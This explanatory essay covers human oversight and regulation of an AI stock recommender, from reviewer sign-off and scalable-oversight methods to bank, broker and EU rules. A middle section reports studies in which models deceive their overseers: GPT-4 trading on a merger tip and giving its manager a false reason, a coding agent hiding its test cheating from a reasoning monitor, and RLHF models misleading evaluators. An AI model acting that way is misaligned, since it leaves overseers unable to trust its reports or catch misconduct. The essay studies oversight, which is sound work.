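Many firms have a person approve every output instead of waiting for an alarm. At the stock recommender's firm, a reviewer signs each list before it goes out. She knows no more about next year's returns than the subscribers do, so it is unclear what her approval adds.

### Four levels of human involvement

In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) explains that the toolkit is non-binding. A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four levels of human involvement. The last two columns apply them to the stock recommender.

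| Level | What the system may do | In the stock recommender | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act alone, and a person uses or ignores its output as she likes | A subscriber reads the list and buys what she wants | Nobody trades |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts on an output only if a person approves | The list goes out once the reviewer signs it | The firm holds the list back |
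| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The list goes out at 9:00 unless the reviewer stops it | The list goes out |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without any human involvement | A program buys the ten stocks for every subscriber | The program trades |

One service can involve people at several levels. The recommender's reviewer is in the loop, while its subscribers are in control. These levels describe who can stop the system, but not whether that person has any grounds for stopping it. If the reviewer approves every list, subscribers receive the same lists they would without her.

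### What approval adds

A reviewer can catch visible faults, such as a company that has gone bankrupt, a price that is missing a digit, or a rationale that quotes a profit figure that isn't in the accounts. Automated consistency checks find many such faults with less effort, but a person may spot one that nobody wrote a check for.

The reviewer's judgement of the picks themselves is much harder to assess. Suppose the model proposes 12 stocks a month and she removes two. If she removes them at random, the expected success rate doesn't change. If the stocks she removes would have been right 45% of the time and those she keeps are right 55% of the time, she has raised the rate from 53.3% to 55%. Confirming that improvement with the usual error rates would require the outcomes of about 185 removed stocks, which would take almost nine years including the 12-month wait, even longer than it takes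 to judge the recommender.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They note that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can act on them. Badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person has the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm.

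They also distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at many outputs together and can lead to retraining or redesign. The monthly signature on the recommender's list is real-time oversight and can stop a faulty list. Only someone who looks at years of results can discover that the picks are no better than chance, so the firm shouldn't expect the monthly reviewer to do this.

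Approval can also affect the people who receive the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with customers of a large German savings bank, comparing investment advice from an AI system alone with advice from an AI system and a banker together. According to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, the bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse, and customers followed the joint advice more closely. Yang and colleagues found that this was because the presence of a person made the advice more appealing, not because customers thought the banker had improved it.

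That is good for customers if the advice is good. But subscribers might invest more if the recommender's firm advertised that an analyst reviews every list, even if her review had no effect on the success rate.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a laboratory. Each participant played an investor with particular preferences, discussed four stocks with an adviser built on a small language model, and then ranked the stocks. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited those preferences, so the researchers could compare the participant's ranking with a correct one.

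When the adviser had correctly identified most of the preferences, participants' rankings had an average correlation of 0.48 with the expert's. When it had misidentified them, the correlation was −0.23, worse than the 0.11 for an adviser that received no preferences. Yet participants gave the personalised adviser and the one without preferences similar ratings for trust and satisfaction.

In a second comparison, participants were more willing to use an adviser with an extroverted manner than one with a conscientious manner (5.5 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale), although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to the extroverted one. The study had only 60 usable participants and used a weak model. It also used "correct" to mean suitable, which an expert can judge today, whereas no one can yet verify whether a stock will beat the index.

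But people don't simply obey AI advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise the allocation. Both recommendations were based on the same table of products, but OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o had produced a more cautious one. Participants knew the recommendation came from an AI system, but not which one.

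About 81% of them revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half the suggested change. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations remained in people's final portfolios. The recommendation they received changed how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios. In effect, part of each person's retirement risk depended on which model produced the advice. Adding a short rationale to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

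Experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations of an AI system's answer improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In the paper's example, a system claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, which a person can trace in far less time than it would take to search for one. A list of the features that most influenced the system's answer gives a reviewer no comparable way to check it.

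Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from published studies, looking for cases where a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where the explanation let people check the answer. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit, including one on predicting stock prices. In the remaining three, people did well with the system's answers and confidence scores, so it was unclear whether the explanations had helped. After the results were published, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, so the split is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

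*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment with an assistant for people who review debt cases that courts may decide without hearing from the defendant. The assistant cited passages in the case documents. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they worked 24% to 34% faster. An explanation should help with this kind of task because the answer is in the documents and the citation shows the reviewer where to look.

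A citation can help someone reviewing a trading recommendation confirm that a company's profits rose. But she cannot look up next year's returns, and she still has to guess whether the share price already reflects the increase.

Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether a person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the system. Many researchers instead count reliance as appropriate if the person accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. By that standard, a subscriber who follows all 120 picks in a year makes about 54 mistakes, none of which she could have recognised at the time.

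Suppose the recommender's picks are right 55% of the time and the reviewer's own picks are right half the time. She should leave the recommender's picks alone unless she sees a fault. Replacing one pick in five with her own would lower the success rate from 55% to 54%. But this standard requires estimates of how often each of them is right, which the firm lacks for the first six years.

### Signs of empty review

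A firm can't measure whether its reviewer approves the right picks, but it can look for signs that she isn't reviewing anything. The easiest sign to collect is approval time. The record for Aldmoor Instruments shows that she approved the pick after four minutes, although the model had used 14 articles. If each had 600 words, reading them all would take more than half an hour, so she can't have read them closely. A long approval time is much weaker evidence of careful work, because she may have opened the file and then done something else. If the firm sets a minimum time, she can wait until it has passed.

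Override rates are harder to interpret. A reviewer who never rejects a pick may be inattentive, or the picks may have no visible faults. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate can depend on the reviewer. The paper analyses the personal-finance decisions of 455 people who received AI advice but never learned whether they had decided well. Each problem had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them.

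In the group that received advice on every problem, people who rated themselves as financial experts accepted it 38.2% of the time on the last two problems, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. The advice was sound in every case, so the self-rated experts' refusals caught no errors, but a firm that judged reviewers by override rates would have concluded that they were much more critical. Some refusals were harmless, since a participant who had already chosen one good option lost nothing by declining the other.

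The rates also depended on the AI's earlier behaviour. In another group, the AI gave no advice on two of the earlier problems. Acceptance on the last two problems in that group was 53.3% among self-rated experts and 68.1% among the others, although the advice was no better.

A substantial override rate doesn't show that the overrides are good. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice in courts, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites research in which only some judges did better than the algorithm they overruled.

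A firm can learn more by asking the reviewer for her own estimate before she sees the model's. Suppose she gives a stock a 45% chance of beating the index, sees the model's 57%, and changes her answer to 56%. She has moved 11 of the 12 points towards the model, so her approval adds almost no independent judgement. Moving that far may be sensible if the model forecasts better than she does, but the firm shouldn't count her approval as a second opinion.

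The firm can also test the reviewer's attention with planted cases. If she normally catches half of the faults of a certain kind, she will miss five in a row only about 3% of the time. She may become more careful, though, if she can recognise the tests.

Reviewers aren't always to blame when they approve recommendations without really checking them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation weakens the skills operators need when the automation fails. An analyst who has spent five years signing off lists of recommended trades may no longer be good at analysing companies.

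Their paper argues for remedies, including rotating reviewers and having them practise the underlying work, but doesn't test them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers should train on cases known to be wrong, and that overruling the system should not harm their careers. The second condition is easy to break by accident, for example by paying reviewers for each recommendation they process.

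### The general problem of scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot judge the answer unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a problem of the time and effort that checking takes. In its example, the owner of a cleaning robot could spend hours inspecting the office after every cleaning, but the robot needs feedback on a great many attempts. In practice she will use a quick check, such as whether she sees any dirt when she arrives, and the robot may learn to pass that check without cleaning properly.

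*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a similar effect with language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 points on programming problems, although the model had not improved at the tasks.

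Mitchell and colleagues cite later research showing that, in ordinary use, flattering models endorse users' behaviour more often than other people do, and that users trust and prefer these models. They also warn of a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve poor outputs and developers then train on those approvals. If the firm retrained its recommender on the reviewer's approvals, the model could learn to choose stocks that are easy to justify.

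#### Judging the process

People or programs can supervise a system by rewarding it for the right final answer (outcome supervision) or by judging each step that led to it (process supervision). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained one model to predict whether a mathematical solution had the right final answer, and another on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Both models then chose the best of up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 problems. The model trained on step judgements chose correctly for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers.

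Developers have not settled on process supervision since then. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it was hard to define a single step and to judge reliably whether it was correct, so it mainly rewarded final answers that a program could check. Mathematical proofs have no final answer to compare, so the company's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) returned to grading the argument, using one model to find faults and another to check whether those faults were real. Errors in such arguments can still go unnoticed. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error.

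Courts have long judged process for a similar reason. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American judges, who often can't assess an agency's science, require it to keep records and give reasons. They tend to ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. This keeps agencies accountable to some extent, but the procedures accumulate. Revising one limit on air pollution took three years and a 200-page preamble.

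A reviewer of the stock recommender's output can check that the data were current and that the firm followed its approved method. But unlike the conclusion of a mathematical proof, a stock pick can still fail when every step behind it is sound. Nobody can confirm the most important step, from "profits are rising" to "the stock will beat the index", by inspecting it.

#### Breaking the task into pieces

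Decomposition divides a task that is too large to check into parts that a person can check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, until only one summary remained. The people who trained it compared each summary with a short text and never had to read the whole book. Other people who had read the books then rated the final summaries. About 5% received six out of seven points, similar to the average summary by a person, and about 15% received five.

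AI agents in 2026 routinely divide work into steps, but this makes the work easier to check only if the steps suit the person checking them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce intermediate results faster than people can review them, and that handing work from one model to another can hide important information.

A reviewer could divide a stock pick into questions about sales, debts, competitors and price, and check the first two against the company's accounts. Deciding how to weigh the answers would still be just as hard.

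#### Critique and debate

A second AI system can look for faults and leave the person to check what it finds. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. A critic could similarly help someone reviewing a trading recommendation by pointing to a misquoted profit figure, which she can look up, but an objection that the stock is too expensive would only give her another opinion.

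In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued over a question about a story that the judge could not read, and they could support their claims with verified quotations. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for language-model judges.

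*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. It also beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on other tasks this second comparison gave mixed results.

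*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well weaker models could oversee a stronger one. It measured the skill gap in Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as their opponent. At that gap, the estimated success rate for oversight was about 52% in a debate game but only 10% in a game about finding hidden flaws in code. These figures come from games and a fitted model, so they are rough guides to real deployments.

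*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) tries to help honest debaters whose opponents bury a false claim in a complicated argument. It proposes that one system break its claim into smaller claims and the other estimate how likely each one is to be true. The proof assumes, roughly, that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. That assumption suits stock picks badly, because the recommender's whole advantage is the difference between a 50% and a 55% chance of being right.

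Caputo, writing in 2026, still treats scalable oversight as a speculative route to checking whether an agency's decisions are right.

### From hidden answers to unknown ones

Researchers can score all these experiments because somebody knows the right answer and withholds it from the judge. The table shows where the answer came from in each experiment and the closest equivalent for a stock pick.

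| Method tested | Who or what had the answer | Closest equivalent for a stock pick |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | An answer key | Whether a calculation follows from the accounts |
| Decomposition | People who had read the book | Whether a summary of the company's reports is fair |
| Critique | People who could examine the code | Whether the price data contain a fault |
| Debate | The story the judge could not see | Whether a quotation from the chief executive is real |

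Every entry in the last column is worth checking, but none establishes whether the stock will beat the index. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a quotation from the story could settle the question. In a debate about a stock, the debater who recommends buying can quote rising profits, and the one who advises against it can quote rising debts. Both quotations can be accurate, and neither debater knows how the stock will perform over the year.

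In a debate about a stock, the best available answer may be "a 55% chance", which neither side has a reason to defend. A judge who hears two confident arguments could easily become more certain than the evidence justifies. Experiments on such debates should therefore measure whether judges' probabilities are calibrated, as well as how often they choose the winner.

Showing that debate raises judges' accuracy from 50% to 55% would again take about 617 independent outcomes. Holding 617 debates about different stocks on the same day and waiting a year would not provide that many, because the results would be correlated. Even if the correlation between each pair of results were 0.01, the 617 results would provide about as much information as 86 independent ones.

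The experimental results apply best to the parts of a recommendation that already have a right answer. AI critics and debaters may make a reviewer much better at finding false statements and broken rules, but there is no comparable evidence that they can help her recognise a pick that will succeed.

### The system's own account of its reasons

If a reviewer can't judge the answer, she may look at the reasons the system gives for it. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) shows how this can fail. In the experiment, GPT-4 traded for an invented investment firm that badly needed better results. Its manager had made clear that trading on inside information was unacceptable, but when the model received a tip about an unannounced merger, it bought the shares in most runs. It then usually gave the manager a different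 reason for the trade.

The researchers designed the situation to put the model under pressure, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen at a real firm. But a manager who read only the report would have seen a reasonable explanation for a reasonable-looking trade, and not the model's private reasoning, which was more revealing.

Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers more to read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to check whether a coding agent had cheated on its tests. The second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions. But when the team penalised the agent for reasoning that revealed cheating, the agent learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning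 and still cheated.

A model's reasoning can also be incomplete without any such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The hints were artificial, but a remembered share price could similarly influence a stock pick without the model mentioning it.

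The problem persists in stronger models. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes conceal their failures in reports, and that experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

Written reasoning is therefore better at raising suspicion than at removing it. The reviewer should stop the list if the recommender's reasoning mentions a confidential merger, but if it mentions only rising profits, the reviewer needs a replay with a changed profit figure to find out whether profits affected the recommendation.

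## What financial regulators require

A firm whose subscribers cannot tell good picks from bad ones has little commercial reason to pay for tamper-evident logs, planted cases or a second reviewer. Regulators can require these controls, but most of their rules depend on what kind of firm is selling and whether its software places orders, and hardly any take into account how long it takes to find out whether the software works.

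### Bank models: the 2011 guidance and its replacement

From April 2011 to April 2026, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Banks were supposed to examine the theory behind each model, monitor the model in use and compare its forecasts with outcomes.

Under SR 11-7, a bank should protect the integrity of a model's code by allowing only approved people to change it and by logging every change so that auditors can examine it.

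The other concerned delay. The regulators recognised that a model with a long forecast horizon needs years to build up results. They treated this as a reason for extra checks, advising banks to evaluate the model over shorter periods in the meantime and to use "early warning" measures that begin soon after it goes live. These measures were meant to supplement the full comparison with outcomes. Good early measures are hard to find for the recommender, since one-month returns contain so little information.

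On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the new document reflects fifteen years of supervisory experience. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, contains neither passage. It still recommends validation, monitoring, an inventory of models and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed.

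The agencies now address delayed outcomes only indirectly. They list "data limitations" among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates a model, and say that how it compares forecasts with outcomes depends on the available data. A bank could read this as permission to test the recommender less because the outcomes of its recommendations arrive late.

The agencies also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. This is easier to establish when there has been a visible loss than when a model may have been worthless for six years without anyone knowing.

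SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore cover a conventional statistical model that a large bank used to pick stocks, but not a language model used for the same task, even though its recommendations would take just as long to verify and its backtests would be harder to trust.

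The agencies add that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for excluded systems. In American Banker, the opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to work out the problems of agentic AI for themselves, while another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, emphasizes that they still have a duty to do so.

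In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. That request for information had apparently not appeared by the end of November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has issued a different request, about its examinations of banks' computer systems.

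### What bank examiners now look for

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in the bulletin *Super Intelligence*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence in general and doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people.

In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could be stricter when a failure could have worse consequences, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

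Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners can use to sort systems into four tiers: the consequences of a decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. The list does not include how long it takes to learn whether the system was right.

Reversibility comes closest, but it could mislead an examiner here. The recommender would look fairly safe on that factor because a subscriber can sell a stock in seconds, but for six years she has no reason to sell. The recommender also only gives advice, which lowers its autonomy. By comparison, the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

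The framework covers all four kinds of control. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework's cybersecurity component includes the integrity of data and models, and that monitoring may cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events matters for trading strategies with rare, large losses.

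National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. The OCC also warns against human approval that amounts to clicking a button. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject an output or stop the system. Someone reviewing a trading recommender's outputs could have the expertise, authority and capacity but lack the information.

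Steptoe also reports that, in the OCC's view, validating a system once may not be enough if it changes through updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications. This is sensible for hosted models, which can change overnight. But the OCC's framework does not bind banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first framework specifically for AI from a federal bank regulator, and notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

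Banks may still feel some pressure. In October, sources told Reuters that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions and shut the agents down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

### American rules for brokers and advisers

Brokers and investment advisers have binding duties. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends a stock to an ordinary customer must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the customer's best interest. The SEC judges compliance as of the time of the recommendation, not in hindsight. This is fair to a broker whose sound recommendation fails through bad luck, but a service whose recommendations do no better than chance could also comply for years, provided its original basis was reasonable.

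Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, so they must put the clients' interests first. They must also keep written compliance procedures and review them every year. Since November 2022, the SEC's marketing rule has restricted advertising based on backtests. An adviser may advertise backtested results only if it has policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience, which largely rules them out in advertisements to the general public. This is one of the few rules that address a specific way sellers exploit verification delay.

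The market-access rule, which Knight Capital violated, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they go out and to review those checks every year. The rule works well for errors that appear within seconds, but an order to buy 100 shares at the market price would pass every check even if the recommendation behind it was worthless.

Brokers' record-keeping rules come closer to an audit trail. Since 2023, a broker has been able to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that logs every change and can restore the original. But the retention periods are too short for judging the recommender. A broker has to keep its business communications for three years. By the time the last of the 617 picks comes due, after about six years, the broker could lawfully have thrown away the first 38 of its 62 lists. Advisers have to keep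 most records for five years from the end of the financial year, which is also slightly too short.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, addressed generative AI in its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025. The report creates no new duties, but it suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and have people check the results for errors. The invented record for Aldmoor Instruments has much the same fields.

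In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to find conflicts of interest in predictive software that influences investors, and to eliminate or neutralise their effects. The rule would have covered a recommender that favours stocks its owner wants to sell, but not one with no conflict of interest and no predictive skill. Critics objected that the rule's definition of such software was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

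### European rules

The strictest integrity rules in finance apply to algorithmic trading in the European Union. Under the directive MiFID II and the technical standard RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm before using it and monitor its orders in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must have a "kill function" that cancels all its outstanding orders, and it must assess its own compliance every year. It must also record each material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it. Such a record should include changes like Two Sigma's parameter changes.

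These rules cover software that decides the details of orders with little or no human involvement. They don't cover the stock recommender as long as subscribers place their own orders. If the firm added a program that bought the ten stocks automatically, it would need the tests, the alerts and the change records, even though the picks would be no harder to verify.

Another EU rule applies to people who publish investment recommendations, such as analysts. They must state the period a recommendation covers and list all their recommendations from the previous 12 months. The list must include the bad ones, which makes the record more complete. But the recommender's picks take 12 months to come due, so a reader would see up to 120 predictions and almost no outcomes. A five-year list would show about 480 outcomes.

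The EU's AI Act contains the most complete set of controls, but only for systems it classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires automatic logs of events during the system's life.
- Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can override the system and who know that they may rely on it too much.
- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and protection against attacks such as data poisoning.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

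The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading tools. In finance, it covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that price life and health insurance. The bank whose model refused 300 loan applicants would therefore have to meet these requirements, and its errors are among the hardest to verify. But legislators chose these uses because they affect people's access to important services, not because their errors are hard to detect. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027. Even if the duties covered the recommender, a log kept for six months could be deleted before the outcome of the first pick was known.

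The four levels of human involvement in IOSCO's toolkit don't take verification delay into account either.

The table shows how each set of rules treats the four kinds of control, and whether it makes any allowance for verification delay.

| Rules | Integrity | Records | Monitoring | Human review | Allowance for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (guidance, 2011–2026) | Controlled and logged code changes | Model documentation | Yes | Independent challenge | Yes: early-warning measures |
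| SR 26-2 (guidance, 2026) | Nothing specific | Model documentation, in general terms | Yes | Independent challenge | No |
| OCC framework (for examiners, 2026) | Data and models | Enough to reconstruct significant actions | Average results and rare harmful events | More than nominal approval | Not among the seven risk factors |
| US broker rules (binding) | For stored records | Communications for three years | Supervision of the business | Supervisors | No: judged as of the recommendation |
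| US adviser rules (binding) | Nothing specific | Most records for five years | Annual compliance review | Fiduciary duty, no set procedure | Partly: limits on advertising backtests |
| US market-access rule (binding) | Broker controls the order checks | Written description of the checks | Before each order | Chief executive's yearly certification | Errors appear quickly |
| FINRA report (suggestions, 2026) | Tracking of model versions | Prompts and outputs | Yes | Checks of outputs | No |
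| MiFID II and RTS 6 (binding) | Tests and approval of changes | Who changed what, and who approved it | Real-time alerts | Staff can stop trading | Errors appear quickly |
| EU rules on published recommendations (binding) | Nothing specific | List of the past 12 months | No | No | Period must be stated, but the list is too short |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Protection against tampering and poisoning | Logs for at least six months | Yes | Power to override | No |

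### The same picks from a broker and from a chatbot

An American broker that sells the recommender's monthly list to its customers needs a reasonable basis for the picks, someone to supervise the people who send them out, and records of what it sent. If customers lose money because the broker lied about the system, the SEC can bring a case.

No regulator specifically requires the broker to compare the live parameters with the approved ones each morning, or to record every pick together with its later outcome. The broker's general duty to supervise could be read as including both, but a regulator might not object to their absence until something went wrong. In the EU, a broker that gives personal advice must also ensure that each pick suits the client's finances and goals, but not that it will beat the index. This duty applies even if software produces the advice.

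Suppose an investor asks a general chatbot for ten stocks at the start of each month. The rules on investment recommendations do not currently cover such tools, according to *AI in Capital Markets*, an exploratory study by the Dutch financial regulator AFM (2026). The study also finds that retail investors increasingly treat generative AI as a substitute for regulated guidance, and it proposes that these tools carry disclosures.

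American law is less clear. Anyone paid to give advice about securities may count as an investment adviser, but the law exempts publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covered a newsletter that offered the same impersonal advice to all its readers. A chatbot that tailors its picks to a user's age and savings looks less like a newsletter, and how the exemption applies to it is unsettled. The subscription service in the running example sends everyone the same list, so it could well qualify for the exemption. It might then fall outside adviser regulation, although laws against securities fraud would still apply.

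Two users who ask a chatbot the same question on the same morning may get different stocks, and neither answer has to include a time horizon, so outsiders have no track record to check. Only the provider holds all the conversations, and it may delete them for privacy reasons. The provider can also update the model at any time without telling users.

The information behind the picks can also be manipulated. The AFM cites a 2025 analysis which found that the AI search service Perplexity took more than 6% of its citations from the discussion site Reddit, where anyone can praise a stock. The regulator warns that poisoned data makes a model harder to audit, because it is harder to show why the model gave a particular answer. It suggests that EU market abuse law may need a new interpretation to cover people who manipulate the data that models use instead of trading to move prices themselves.

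A disclosure that the advice comes from AI would leave most of these gaps open. The user would know the source of the recommendations but still not know how often they are right, and no one would have to track their accuracy.

### General principles or specific duties

Regulators and much of the industry prefer technology-neutral rules, which apply the same principles to every method and adjust the controls to the risk. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members trade in wholesale markets, argues for this approach in *AI in Trading* (2026).

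It argues that risk comes from the task a model performs, not from the technique. An AI forecast of trading volume that feeds an ordinary order-splitting program is much like the statistical forecast it replaced. As models become harder to explain, firms should put more effort into monitoring outputs and setting independent limits on prices, order sizes and total positions. Such limits cap the loss whatever the model does, even if nobody understands it.

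The other problem is defining which tools a rule covers. Techniques change faster than regulation, and a rule aimed at advanced software can easily cover simple tools too, as the SEC's abandoned proposal shows. A rule only for AI could also push firms back to human analysts, who are harder to check.

The opposing argument is that those limits stop orders that are too large or too far from the market price, whereas bad advice usually leads to orders that look normal. FMSB also points out that people can assess a forecast's accuracy "after the event". They can do this within the hour for a forecast that guides the next hour's trades, but the recommender's users would have to wait six years. Until then, a firm that scaled its controls to the losses it had seen so far would have little reason to strengthen them.

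General principles also let a firm judge how much risk it runs. A firm that profits while its failures stay hidden is badly placed to judge that honestly. Liability, which helped buyers most in the credence-goods experiments, requires an enforceable duty, and neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework creates one. A duty to record who changed a model and who approved it is easy to enforce because an inspector can check compliance today. European trading firms already have this duty.

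FMSB's argument that existing frameworks suffice is persuasive for the systems it studied, which mostly make quick forecasts inside larger trading programs. It left generative AI largely aside because it found no firms using it directly to trade. The argument also relied partly on SR 11-7, which FMSB described as applying equally to AI and older models. Two months later the agencies withdrew SR 11-7 and excluded generative AI from its replacement, so American bank guidance no longer applies equally to all types of model.

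The AFM takes a position between the two. It wants more predictable requirements for firms with well-governed systems and closer scrutiny of opaque ones. It also supports some specific duties, such as naming a person or company responsible for every AI agent that can place orders.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because a rule can address the delay between a forecast and its outcome without mentioning AI. SR 11-7's advice on long forecast horizons did this. It applied to both simple regressions and neural networks, and a bank could scale it to the money at stake. A binding version could require any seller of forecasts to log each one before its outcome, keep the log until there are enough outcomes to judge the service, and report the results. A small newsletter could do this, since its log would be only ten lines a month.

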